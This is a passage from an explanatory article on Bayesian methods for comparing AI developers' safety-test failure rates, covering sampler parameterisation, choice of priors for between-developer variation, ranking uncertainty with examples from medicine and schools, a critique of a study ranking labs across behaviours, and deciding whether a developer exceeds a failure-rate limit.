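The developer effects plausibly lie within about 1.0 of zero if τ is 0.5, but within only about 0.02 if τ is 0.01. With five developers, the narrower region is about 300 million (50⁵) times smaller. Steps that suit the wide region are far too large for the narrow one, so the sampler tends to miss small values of τ. The estimate of τ is then too high, and the analysis shrinks the developers' estimated rates too little.

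The usual solution is the non-centred form, which replaces each developer effect with

aⱼ = τ × zⱼ, where zⱼ ~ Normal(0, 1)

The sampler now samples τ and zⱼ, and the software calculates aⱼ afterwards. The prior range of zⱼ does not depend on τ, so there is no narrow region to enter. The statistical model has not changed. Luettgau and colleagues write every layer this way in their comparison of two language models. They cite slow sampling and many divergences, which are steps where the numerical calculation breaks down, as signs that the change is needed.

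The non-centred form works best when the data only weakly constrain each developer's rate. For a developer with thousands of runs, the data fix aⱼ almost exactly, so zⱼ has to shrink as τ grows, and the sampler has to follow a narrow curve. As a guide, the non-centred form suits developers with pooling weights near 0, and the original form suits those with weights near 1. An evaluator can use different forms for different developers in the same model.

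The evaluator needs to check the sampler whichever form they choose. Amer and Long cite a recommendation that R̂, which compares separate chains of samples and equals 1 when they agree, should be below 1.01. They also cite a minimum of 400 effectively independent samples. Six of the ten versions of their model did not meet the R̂ limit for at least one parameter.

With few developers, an evaluator can sometimes avoid sampling. In a beta-binomial model with one rate per developer, the evaluator can integrate out the rates exactly, which leaves only the prior's mean and strength unknown. A computer can then evaluate a fine grid of values for both, including values of τ very close to zero that a sampler might never reach.

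## Choosing a prior and showing its effect

An evaluator has to choose a prior for τ to carry the uncertainty about τ through to the results. The choice would hardly matter with many developers, but with five it affects how much a developer's own record counts. The easiest way to judge a value of τ is to translate it into failure rates. The table does this for an average rate of 5% and shows what each value implies for Developer E, which has only 15 runs.

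| τ (logit scale) | Developer one τ above average | 95% of developers lie between | E's estimate after 0/15 | E's estimate after 3/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 4.1% and 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 1.9% and 12.3% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.7% and 27% | 3.8% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.1% and 73% | 2.5% | 17.9% |

(Author's calculations. The estimates for E are posterior means and treat the 5% average as known.)

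If τ is 0.1, E's own runs have almost no effect on its estimate. If τ is 2, some developers almost never fail and others fail most of the time. An evaluator who finds the last row less plausible than the second already has prior information about τ.

### Uniform, inverse-gamma and half-t priors

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) compares several priors that statisticians had used when they wanted the prior to have little influence on the result. A uniform prior treats all values of τ as equally likely. An inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior applies to τ², and analysts usually set ε to a small number such as 0.001, hoping to make the prior uninformative. A half-t prior is the positive half of a t distribution centred on zero. With one degree of freedom it is a half-Cauchy, which has a very long upper tail, and it approaches a half-normal, which has a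 short tail, as the degrees of freedom increase.

Gelman first applied the uniform and inverse-gamma priors to the SAT-coaching experiments in eight schools. With the uniform prior, the data supported values of τ up to about 20 points, with a slight tail above that. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior concentrated τ between about 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior largely reproduced the prior. An inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior was worse because it had a sharp peak near zero.

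The peak has such a large effect because data can never rule out a τ of zero. Chance alone could have produced the observed differences, so the likelihood stays above zero as τ shrinks. Among the values of τ that the data allow, an inverse-gamma prior with a tiny ε strongly favours those close to zero. Making ε smaller moves the peak closer to zero and draws more of the posterior probability there, so it never makes the prior neutral.

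The uniform prior has the opposite problem when there are very few groups. Gelman repeated the analysis with only the first three schools, and the posterior had an extremely long upper tail that included unreasonably high values of τ, which lead to too little pooling. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points, somewhat above the spread he expected, removed much of the tail and barely changed the results for small τ. He recommends starting with a uniform prior when there are at least about five groups and using a half-t prior when there are fewer. With one or two groups, the uniform prior does not produce a valid posterior.

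The next table applies six priors to developers A to D, whose observed rates run from 3% to 7.5%.

| Prior | Posterior median of τ | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on τ | 0.54 | 0.09 to 3.1 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 to 1.4 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.9 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.05 to 1.2 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 0.32 | 0.04 to 1.3 |
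| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 0.77 | 0.44 to 1.8 |

(Author's calculations on the logit scale, with a normal approximation for each developer and a flat prior on the average.)

Depending on the prior, the median of τ ranges from 0.32 to 0.77, and the upper limits differ even more. If the average failure rate is 5%, a developer one τ above average would fail 12% of the time at the lowest upper limit and 54% at the highest.

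The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior made τ too small in the schools example but makes it large here, because it gives τ only a 2% chance of being below 0.5, whatever the units. A τ of 0.5 is tiny in SAT points but substantial on the logit scale. The inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior is sensitive to ε even with these fairly informative data. The posterior probability that τ is below 0.1 is 3% with the uniform prior, 12% with ε at 0.001, and 35% with ε at 0.000001 (author's calculation).

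Other work mostly supports the half-t family. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors. Coverage was similar, but the inverse-gamma intervals were shorter. Polson and Scott argue in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default when an analysis needs a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1).

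### Setting the scale

In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) give more specific advice for meta-analyses of two to five studies, about as many groups as a comparison of AI developers has. They mostly use half-normal priors and find that the scale matters more than the exact shape. For log odds ratios, which compare two groups within each study, they suggest a scale of 0.5, which gives τ a median of 0.34 and a 5% chance of exceeding 1. For the log odds of a single group they use a scale of 1, because single rates tend to vary more between studies than treatment effects do. A developer's failure rate is a single rate, so a scale of 1 is the closer match.

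The tail can still matter when it is as long as the half-Cauchy's. The three priors below all have a median τ of 0.34.

| Prior | τ exceeded with 5% probability | 95% range for a developer's rate, average 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.7% to 13.5% |
| Half-t, four degrees of freedom, scale 0.46 | 1.3 | 1.4% to 16% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | 4.3 | 0.2% to 61% |

(Author's calculations from the properties that Röver and colleagues tabulate.)

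A long-tailed prior on τ helps if developers differ more than expected, but data from four or five developers may not be enough to outweigh the prior. Röver and colleagues offer a way to check whether a prior allows too much variation. If true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their standard deviation on the logit scale would be 1.81. A prior that gives much probability to τ above 2 therefore gives much probability to developers differing more than if their rates had been picked at random from that range.

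The scale also limits how much other developers' data can contribute. Röver and colleagues illustrate this with four trials in which 363 patients with ulcerative colitis received a placebo. If τ is 0.67, these patients add at most as much information to a fifth trial as 23 of its own patients would. The general limit is (s/τ)², where s is the standard deviation for one observation on the chosen scale. For a failure rate of 5%, s is √(1/0.05 + 1/0.95) = 4.6. Data on other developers, however extensive, therefore add at most as much information as 84 runs of E if τ is 0.5, and 21 runs if τ is 1 (author's calculation).

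Röver and colleagues consider overestimating τ the less harmful error because it leads to wider intervals and less pooling. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to safety tests. For a developer with no failures, a larger τ lowers the estimated failure rate. In the first table, E's estimate falls from 4.6% to 2.5%, so an evaluator who chose a large τ to be cautious would make E look safer.

The average μ also needs a prior, and one that looks vague can again be misleading. A normal prior on the logit scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 gives a 65% probability that the average failure rate is below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of 1.5 spreads the probability much more evenly over the possible rates. The prior on μ usually matters less than the prior on τ. When τ is 0.5, a prior centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale gets about 7% of the weight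 in the estimate of μ, and the data from developers A to D get the rest. But when τ is 2, the prior gets half the weight, because four developers then provide little information about the average (author's calculation).

### Where prior information can come from

An evaluator might get information about τ from experts, similar tests, or earlier rounds of the same test. A developer's previous models mainly provide information about that developer's own rate.

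It is easier to ask experts about failure rates than about τ. Röver and colleagues describe an analysis of breast cancer screening in which the researchers considered it unlikely that a study's relative risk would be less than half or more than twice the average. An evaluator can turn a similar judgement into a prior for τ. Suppose an expert thinks that a developer's odds of failure will rarely be more than four times the average or less than a quarter of it. If the average failure rate is 5%, that means rates between 1.3% and 17.4%. A τ of log(4)/1.96 = 0.71 would put 95% of developers in this range. If the evaluator thinks τ has only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.71, the half-normal prior should have a scale of 0.71/1.96 = 0.36.

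A test with several categories of harm may itself provide some information about τ. Gelman analysed an agricultural experiment with nine sources of variation and gave their nine standard deviations a common half-Cauchy prior, whose scale he estimated from the data. This greatly reduced the highest plausible values compared with separate uniform priors, but changed most of the medians only slightly. An evaluator with ten categories of harm could treat the ten values of τ in the same way. But if the same five developers appear in every category, the ten values provide less information than they would with a separate set of developers for each category.

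Medicine has gone furthest in building priors from past results. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* (Turner, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) analyses 14,886 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, with 77,237 study results. Half of the meta-analyses had three studies or fewer, usually too few to estimate τ well alone, but together they show which values are common. The paper gives a log-normal prior for τ² in each of 80 settings, defined by 16 types of outcome and five types of treatment comparison. In trials of drugs against a placebo or control, the median τ is about 0.14 for deaths from any cause and 0.39 for adverse events (author's conversion from τ²).

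One of their examples combines four trials that compared two drug treatments after the insertion of a coronary stent. The outcome was major bleeding.

| Method | Estimate of τ² | Odds ratio for major bleeding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional moment estimate | 0.59 | 0.37 (0.14 to 0.98) |
| Prior for this setting | 0.04 | 0.54 (0.23 to 0.92) |
| Prior for healthcare in general | 0.16 | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.94) |
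| Uniform prior on τ from 0 to 5 | 1.66 | 0.36 (0.03 to 2.18) |

The conventional estimate of τ² had a confidence interval from 0.005 to 30, so the four trials provided almost no information about its value. The interval for the odds ratio excluded 1 (no difference between the treatments) with either empirical prior, but not with the uniform prior. An informative prior can also make results look less certain. In a second example, on acupuncture for cocaine dependence, the conventional estimate of τ² was zero. The prior raised it to 0.03 and widened the interval for the odds ratio from 0.78–1.55 to 0.71–1.94.

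AI evaluators cannot simply copy these priors, because the priors describe variation in odds ratios. An odds ratio compares two groups of patients in the same trial, so many of the differences between trial populations cancel. The nearest AI equivalent would be the effect of adding a safeguard to each developer's models, not the developers' failure rates. Such priors need checking even when used for their intended purpose. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, derived similar priors from 6,492 meta-analyses of continuous outcomes. Their general prior gives a 5% chance that τ exceeds 2.43 standard deviations of the outcome, which Röver and colleagues consider rather extreme.

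Nuclear engineers face a problem more like E's, since a plant may have operated for years without a particular component failing. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers how to estimate both generic failure rates and rates for individual plants. Analysts usually base the prior for each plant's rate on the variation between plants, then update it with the plant's own record. Suppose this prior is equivalent to half a failure in 50 years of operation, or 0.01 per year. A plant with no failures in ten years then has an estimated rate of 0.5/60, or about 0.008 per year, instead of zero. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors, far more than there are leading AI developers, but when plants differ widely, the estimated average across plants can still depend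 strongly on the type of distribution the analyst assumes.

It is unclear whether anyone has built a collection like Turner's for AI safety tests. A useful one would need many past comparisons, each covering several developers and several models from each developer. It would need the number of failures for each model and prompt, because published averages are not enough to separate τ from ω. It would also need to record the judge, the harness and the kind of failure. Past estimates suggest that the kind of failure matters a great deal. The variance between model families was estimated at zero in the hospital-robot and vending-machine tests, whereas in *RefusalBench* the average refusal rates of developers other than Anthropic had a standard deviation of 2.8 on the logit scale, so a single prior for all these tests would have to be very wide.

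A hundred AI safety tests might all compare the same five or ten companies, a problem Turner and colleagues largely avoided because their meta-analyses cover thousands of different studies. These tests would show how much those companies differ on various measures, but would provide much less information about how much a new company might differ from them.

### Old results and new models

Results from a developer's previous model can inform the prior for its next one, but they can mislead if the training method or safety policy has changed. Suppose the old model failed 10 of 400 runs (2.5%) and the evaluator has 50 runs of the new one. If each old run counts as much as a new one, the old results will dominate the estimate, but ignoring them would waste information.

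A power prior counts each old run as a fraction of a new one by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.1, 10 failures in 400 old runs count as one failure in 40 runs. The evaluator adds these discounted counts to the original beta prior, which is worth two failures in 40 runs, and then adds the new data.

A robust mixture lets the new results influence how much the old ones count. Here, the evaluator gives 50% probability to a prior that includes all the old data and 50% to the original beta prior alone. Bayes' rule then shifts the weight towards whichever prior predicted the new results better. Röver and colleagues suggest such mixtures when it is doubtful that outside information applies.

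| New model's failures (illustration) | Old data ignored | Power of 0.1 | Old data in full | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 4/50 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| 10/50 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 13.3% |

With ten failures, the mixture's weight on the old data falls from 50% to 0.1%, so the old data barely affect the estimate. The power prior discounts the old runs by the same amount however badly they fit the new ones. But it takes enough new runs for the mixture to reveal a mismatch between the old and new data. After no failures in 15 runs, the weight on the old data would rise only from 50% to 56%, so the estimate would still depend heavily on the 50% the evaluator chose at the start.

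Data from one developer's old and new models aren't enough to determine the right power, but the within-developer SD, ω, gives some guidance. If ω is 0.5, the old model's 400 runs are equivalent to about 68 runs of the new one, a power of 0.17; if ω is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 24, a power of 0.06 (author's calculation, ignoring other developers' data). An announced major change in the developer's safety training would justify a lower power.

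### Showing how much the prior matters

The beta prior used for E in the previous section carried the same weight as 40 runs. The simplest way to show its influence is to repeat the calculation with a much weaker prior and a much stronger one, both with the same 5% average.

| Prior worth | Weight on E's own rate | Estimate after 0/15 (95% interval) | Estimate after 3/15 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
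| 4 runs | 79% | 1.1% (0.0% to 7.9%) | 16.8% (4.1% to 36.1%) |
| 40 runs | 27% | 3.6% (0.5% to 9.9%) | 9.1% (3.1% to 17.9%) |
| 400 runs | 4% | 4.8% (3.0% to 7.1%) | 5.5% (3.6% to 7.9%) |

After three failures, the estimate ranges from 5.5% to 16.8% depending on the prior. Readers would miss this if a report gave only the 9.1%. For A, with 12 failures in 400 runs, the same three priors give 3.0%, 3.2% and 4.0%, so the strongest prior makes a noticeable difference even there. Reports should also say which prior the evaluator chose in advance, so that readers know which row is the main result.

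The prior worth four runs is weak, but it still favors very low rates. A beta distribution with so little information and a low average piles up near zero, so this prior gives a 55% probability that E's rate is below 1% before E is tested. Its upper limit after 0/15 is therefore lower than the one from the prior worth 40 runs (author's calculation).

An evaluator can discover such surprises by simulating from the prior before the test:

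1. Draw values of μ and τ from their priors.
2. Draw a true failure rate for each developer.
3. Draw the number of failures in each developer's planned runs.
4. Repeat several thousand times and look at the simulated results.

If many simulated developers fail on nearly every run, and no one familiar with the models would expect that, the prior is too wide. For example, with an average failure rate of 5% and a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1, about 8% of developers would fail more than half of their runs. With a half-normal prior of the same scale, only about 1% would (author's calculation).

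After the test, the evaluator can use the same simulation to check whether the data conflict with the prior. Under the beta prior worth 40 runs, a developer has a 6% chance of failing at least three of 15 runs, so three failures are unusual but not a strong reason to reject the prior. The chance of five or more failures is only 0.5%, so if that happened, the evaluator should ask whether E belongs with the other developers. With so few runs, though, the check misses many problems. A developer with a true failure rate of 20% has only a 16% chance of failing five or more.

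The evaluator should report the prior and posterior for τ together. Röver and colleagues analysed two trials of a drug for children with liver transplants. The data were consistent with a τ of zero and with values as high as 10 or 20, and the posterior was almost identical to the prior. Readers who saw only the posterior might have thought that the trials had measured τ.

Bayesian intervals can also be too narrow if the prior is wrong. A 95% credible interval contains the true value 95% of the time when averaged over the prior distribution. Röver and colleagues note that coverage can be lower when the true τ is larger than expected under the prior.

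### Can an evaluator use the prior to favour a developer?

An evaluator who wants E to look safe could choose the prior after seeing the results, picking the one worth four runs if there were no failures, which gives 1.1%, and the one worth 400 runs if there were three, which gives 5.5%. Luettgau and colleagues list the choice of prior among the decisions their framework leaves to the analyst. They consider it an advantage that analysts must state their assumptions openly, and point out that maximum likelihood has a hidden assumption equivalent to a uniform prior. Comparing developers without an explicit prior still involves a choice, because no pooling amounts to setting τ to infinity and complete pooling amounts to setting it to zero.

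Registering the prior publicly before the test removes much of the opportunity for favouritism. In the example, the prior strength that favours E depends on the result, so an evaluator who has to choose in advance can't be sure of helping E. The evaluator could still help E by giving its prior a low average, but registration exposes that choice, and the evaluator would have to explain why E's prior differs from everyone else's.

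A second safeguard is to show results from a sceptical and a favourable prior side by side. For example, each prior could carry as much weight as 40 runs, with a mean of 15% for the sceptical prior and 1% for the favourable one.

| E's results (illustration) | Favourable prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0/15 | 0.7% | 10.9% |
| 3/15 | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| 30/600 | 4.8% | 5.6% |

The gap between the two estimates is always 5.6/(40 + n), where n is the number of runs, so it falls below one percentage point after about 520 runs. When planning the test, an evaluator can use this formula to find how many runs would satisfy both a sceptic and a supporter of the developer.

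Neither safeguard settles what to do about E after 15 runs, because estimates of 0.7% and 10.9% could lead to opposite decisions. Someone still has to decide which prior is reasonable or wait for more data. The evaluator also chooses the pair of priors, and can choose them to make one side look extreme. Röver and colleagues warn that multiple analyses can produce inconsistent conclusions, and they prefer a single prior, possibly a mixture, that reflects the real uncertainty. That is a good rule for making a decision, but readers still benefit from seeing the alternatives as a check.

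Registering a prior does not guarantee that it was chosen without knowing who would benefit, because many results for AI models are public before an evaluator starts. A registered prior can also turn out to be badly wrong. Gelman regards weakly informative priors as provisional and recommends changing them when the posterior makes no sense. That is sensible in research, but in a contested comparison it lets the evaluator choose a prior after seeing the results, which registration was supposed to prevent. The evaluator can reduce this problem by registering the conflict check and a replacement prior in case the check fails, and by publishing the results under both priors.

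An outside body could set the prior instead. Röver and colleagues report that IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, was deriving a distribution for τ from all its published reports to help choose a prior for future assessments. They argue that a standard prior would prevent disputes after the results are known. AI evaluators could do the same, but without a large archive of comparable assessments like IQWiG's, they would have to base the prior mainly on expert judgement. The experts who know the models best often work for the companies being compared.

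## Ranking developers, judging a threshold and reporting

Readers of a comparison usually want to know which developer is safest, but a developer's rank is harder to establish than its rate because the rank depends on every developer's rate. In the five-developer table, A failed 3% of its runs and C failed 4%. Chance could easily produce an error of one point in either rate, which could reverse their order. More runs make each rate more precise, but they can't rank two developers whose true rates are the same.

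### The probability of each rank

An evaluator who has fitted a Bayesian model can calculate the probability of every rank by simulation:

1. Draw one failure rate for each developer from the posterior, taking all of them from the same step of the sampler so that shared uncertainty is preserved.
2. Rank the developers by these rates.
3. Repeat several thousand times and count how often each developer takes each rank.

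The table does this for the five developers, using the beta prior worth 40 runs. Rank 1 is the lowest failure rate.

| Developer | Pooled rate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2% | 39% | 44% | 16% | 1% | <1% | 1.8 |
| E | 3.6% | 46% | 19% | 17% | 9% | 9% | 2.1 |
| C | 4.2% | 14% | 33% | 41% | 10% | 2% | 2.5 |
| B | 5.9% | <1% | 4% | 23% | 58% | 14% | 3.8 |
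| D | 7.3% | <1% | <1% | 4% | 22% | 74% | 4.7 |

(Author's calculations.)

Developer E, with no failures in 15 runs, is the most likely to be the safest, even though A has the lower pooled rate. E also has a 9% chance of being the worst. Both results arise because E's posterior is wide. E's chance of being the safest also depends on the prior, and is close to 90% with a prior equivalent to four runs and about 20% with one equivalent to 400.

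The last column gives each developer's expected rank, which is its average rank over all the draws. A comes before E on this measure. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* orders 13 fertility clinics by expected rank. Expected ranks are less extreme than simple ranks, so the top clinic's was 1.4 rather than 1 and the bottom clinic's was 11.9 rather than 13.

These probabilities describe the tested models on new prompts. To rank the developers' next models, the evaluator has to add a new model effect to each draw. Even if the pooled rates are good estimates of each developer's average, an ω of 0.5 on the logit scale reduces the probability that A's rate is lower than D's from over 99% to about 87% (author's calculation).

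### Confidence sets for ranks

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) uses a frequentist method that needs no prior. It calculates confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs, wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at once 95% of the time. A developer's best possible rank is then one plus the number of developers with clearly lower failure rates, and its worst is the total number of developers minus the number with clearly higher rates.

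*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds the necessary interval width by simulation. The software draws random errors for all the estimates, divides each pairwise difference by its standard error, and records the largest result. The multiplier is the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. For developers A to D it is about 2.6 instead of 1.96, and only the interval for the difference between A and D excludes zero. A could therefore rank anywhere from first to third, D from second to fourth, and B and C anywhere (author's calculation). This version cannot be used for E because E's standard error is zero, but exact tests find no significant difference between E and any other developer, so E could also take any rank.

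Even large samples can leave the middle of a ranking unresolved. Chetverikov and colleagues apply the method to the mathematics scores of 37 countries in the 2018 PISA study of school students. The United Kingdom came 13th, with a 95% confidence set from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been among the top five, but Colombia was last with about 95% confidence.

The evaluator has to decide whether the 95% confidence level applies to one developer's rank or to the whole table. A confidence set for the rank of one developer named in advance can be narrower because it only needs to account for comparisons with that developer. If the evaluator looks for the top developer after seeing the results, the sets need to be correct for all developers together.

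Bootstrapping, which resamples the data and records the ranks each time, is simpler, but it can fail when developers are equally safe. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated models with tied true scores and counted an interval as correct only if it included every rank the tied models share. Bootstrap intervals were correct 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. Rank probabilities calculated from a separate posterior for each developer, without pooling, probably have a similar weakness.

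Every method also depends on choosing the right unit of analysis. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 language models on 57 academic subjects. When they treated each answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, many intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

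*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* found significant differences between models in an overall test, but no pair of models differed significantly after correction. Rank sets based on these pairwise comparisons would therefore run from 1st to 20th for every model.

### Hospitals, schools and league tables

British and American authorities began publishing performance tables for schools, hospitals and surgeons in the 1990s, and statisticians soon objected to the rankings. In one example from *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) compare 325 English schools and colleges using the examination results of 21,654 students. After adjusting for the students' earlier results, they could not distinguish between the institutions in about two thirds of all pairs.

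In another example, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reanalysed deaths after heart surgery in New York State for 17 surgeons, who had between 222 and 762 cases each. With separate estimates, two surgeons had death rates significantly above the state average and one had a rate significantly below it. With partial pooling, only one surgeon still differed significantly from the average. The ranks were even less certain: five surgeons could be confidently placed in the upper or lower half with separate estimates, and only two with pooled estimates.

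Partial pooling can make rates more accurate but ranks less certain, because it shrinks the gaps between estimates more than it narrows their intervals. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter conclude that rankings can be used to screen institutions for further study, but not to judge any of them. Later work on schools was similar. According to Public Finance, George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein concluded that exam results could distinguish very few schools from the average.

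Rankings are least reliable for small institutions. *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, by Marshall and Spiegelhalter, describes a clinic that ranked sixth of 52 with a live birth rate of 21.5%, but from only 82 treatments, so it could not be placed confidently even in the top half. A year earlier, a medical journal had named another clinic the worst in the country because it had no live births, though that clinic had given only 22 treatments. An evaluator who named developer E the safest after 15 runs would make the same mistake at the other end of the ranking.

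Changes in rank are no more reliable. One clinic fell 22 places between two years, although the 4.2-point drop in its birth rate was not statistically significant.

### Why ranking pooled rates does not solve the problem

Ranking raw rates tends to put rarely tested developers at the top or bottom, because their rates vary most by chance. Ranking pooled rates tends to put them in the middle. Their position then depends largely on the prior and on how many runs they happened to get, so the pooled ranking may not be fairer.

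E's pooled rank depends on its number of runs as well as its failures. With no failures in 15 runs, its pooled rate is 3.6% and it ranks behind A. With no failures in 23 runs, it would rank first. If E had failed two of its 15 runs, its raw rate would be 13.3%, far above D's 7.5%, but its pooled rate would be 7.27%, just below D's 7.34%. E would then rank as safer than D, although the chance that E's true failure rate is higher would be close to 50%.

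Pooled rates minimise the expected squared error in the rates, but ordering developers by them does not always minimise the expected squared error in the ranks. To do that, the evaluator should order developers by expected rank. The two orders agree for the five developers but can differ when some posteriors are much wider than others. Both are unfair to a good developer with few runs, which has little chance to prove itself, and to a customer who needs to know about a bad one. It is better to list a developer like E separately as insufficiently tested.

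### Eighteen models from six developers

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to show that developers rank in the same order across many behaviours. It tested 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI on 18 dimensions of behaviour, including several kinds of sycophancy, overconfidence, and false balance (giving two sides equal weight when the evidence favours one).

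Each forced-choice item was a short passage with four blanks, and the model chose one option for each blank. One blank measured the dimension, and its five options had scores from 1 to 5. The other three blanks were decoys meant to hide what the item was testing. Language models wrote the items and other language models screened them, which left 118 to 258 items per dimension.

To compare two developers on a dimension, Bosnjakovic pooled all the scores of each developer's models and used a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher than the other's. A difference counted if it was significant after correction within that dimension and at least 0.2 standard deviations. Of 230 possible pairs of developers across the 18 dimensions, 79 met both criteria.

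The main result concerns the order of the developers. On 14 of the dimensions, one end of the scale is a defined fault. Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with complete coverage on each of these and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k))

Here m is the number of rankings, k is the number of developers, and S is the sum of squared deviations of the developers' rank totals from their average. The totals were 23 for Anthropic, 32 for OpenAI, 39 for Mistral, 53 for Google and 63 for Meta, so S is 1,032 and W is 0.527. The published p-value is 6 in a million. Anthropic ranked first or second on 13 of the 14 dimensions, and Meta ranked last on ten.

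Bosnjakovic acknowledges several limits. The study includes only about three models per developer, so the pooled tests treat repeated measurements of a few models as independent evidence. The line-ups are also unequal, since Anthropic's includes a flagship model while Google's consists mostly of its cheaper Flash models. Removing one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, would move Meta from fifth to third on emotional sycophancy and false balance. Bosnjakovic keeps the model because customers use such models to save money, which is reasonable for a claim about what Meta offers.

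Leaving out whole developers changes the overall result less. W falls to 0.42 without Meta and to 0.44 without Anthropic. False balance appears twice among the 14 dimensions, the second time with new items and a reversed scale, but dropping the second version lowers W only to 0.51 (author's calculations). So the agreement between the rankings doesn't depend on a single developer or on the duplicated dimension.

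### What the p-value leaves out

The p-value of 6 in a million assumes that the 14 rankings would be independent if developers made no difference. They would not be, because all 14 are based on the same models. If a developer has only three models and one is weak at everything, that developer will rank badly on most dimensions even if its training methods are no worse than anyone else's.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model fits this description. Bosnjakovic gives separate scores for the six Anthropic and Meta models on four dimensions, and this model scores worst on all four. More generally, if developers had no effect but lasting traits of individual models accounted for 60% of the variance in the developers' averages on each dimension, W would average about 0.53, almost exactly the observed value (author's calculation).

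A better test reassigns whole models to developers at random:

1. Keep each model's scores on all 14 dimensions together.
2. Shuffle the models among the developers, so that each developer still has the same number.
3. Recalculate the developers' averages, their ranks and W.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which W is at least 0.527.

With five developers and three models each, there are 1,401,400 possible groupings, so this test can give a very small p-value if the developers differ. If the developers have similar ranges of model sizes, the evaluator can shuffle only models of similar size, so that a group of three small models never arises. Even then, a small p-value would show only that models from the same developer resemble one another, which could be because they have similar release dates.

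The paper gives separate scores for only two of the developers, so readers cannot run this test themselves. On two of the four dimensions, every Anthropic model scores better than every Meta model, which is some evidence of a developer effect. However, with three models from each developer, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Bosnjakovic also divides the standard deviation of the developers' averages by the typical standard deviation within developers and gets between 0.84 and 2.09 on most dimensions. If developers were identical, this ratio would usually be about 0.6 (author's calculation). A real difference between developers is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the figure of 6 in a million suggests.

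The same problem affects another of the study's results. In four comparisons between an older model and its successor, the newer model had lower scores on 26 of 30 dimensions, with a published p-value of 3 in 100,000. But there are only four pairs of models, and the newer model did better on most dimensions in all four. If either model in a pair were equally likely to do better on most dimensions, the probability of that result would be 1 in 16.

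Bosnjakovic also contrasts the 14 dimensions with three that have no right answer, such as attitudes to economic inequality. For those three, W was 0.289 and not significant. Three rankings are too few to support the contrast, because even a W of 0.527 would have a p-value of about 0.18 (author's calculation).

### Deciding whether a developer exceeds a limit

A regulator or customer often needs to know whether a developer's failure rate is above an acceptable limit, whatever its rank. The posterior gives this probability directly: it is the share of draws above the limit. The right decision then depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the rate exceeds the limit, flagging the developer has the lower expected cost when

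p > cost of wrongly flagging / (cost of wrongly flagging + cost of wrongly clearing)

If wrongly flagging a developer is as bad as wrongly clearing one, the evaluator should flag any developer whose probability of exceeding the limit is above 50%. If wrongly clearing a developer is nine times as bad, the cutoff falls to 10%. The table applies both cutoffs to a limit of 5%.

| Developer | Probability that rate exceeds 5% | Equal costs | Wrongly clearing nine times as costly | Probability that rate exceeds 10% |
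|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | Clear | Clear | <0.1% |
| B | 82% | Flag | Flag | <0.1% |
| C | 24% | Clear | Flag | <0.1% |
| D | 99% | Flag | Flag | 0.9% |
| E | 24% | Clear | Flag | 2.4% |

(Author's calculations.)

C and E have the same probability of exceeding a 5% limit, but for different reasons. C's 200 runs suggest a rate slightly below the limit, while E's 15 runs provide little evidence about its rate. With a 10% limit, E is the most likely to exceed it, ahead of D, even though D has the highest pooled rate and E has had no failures.

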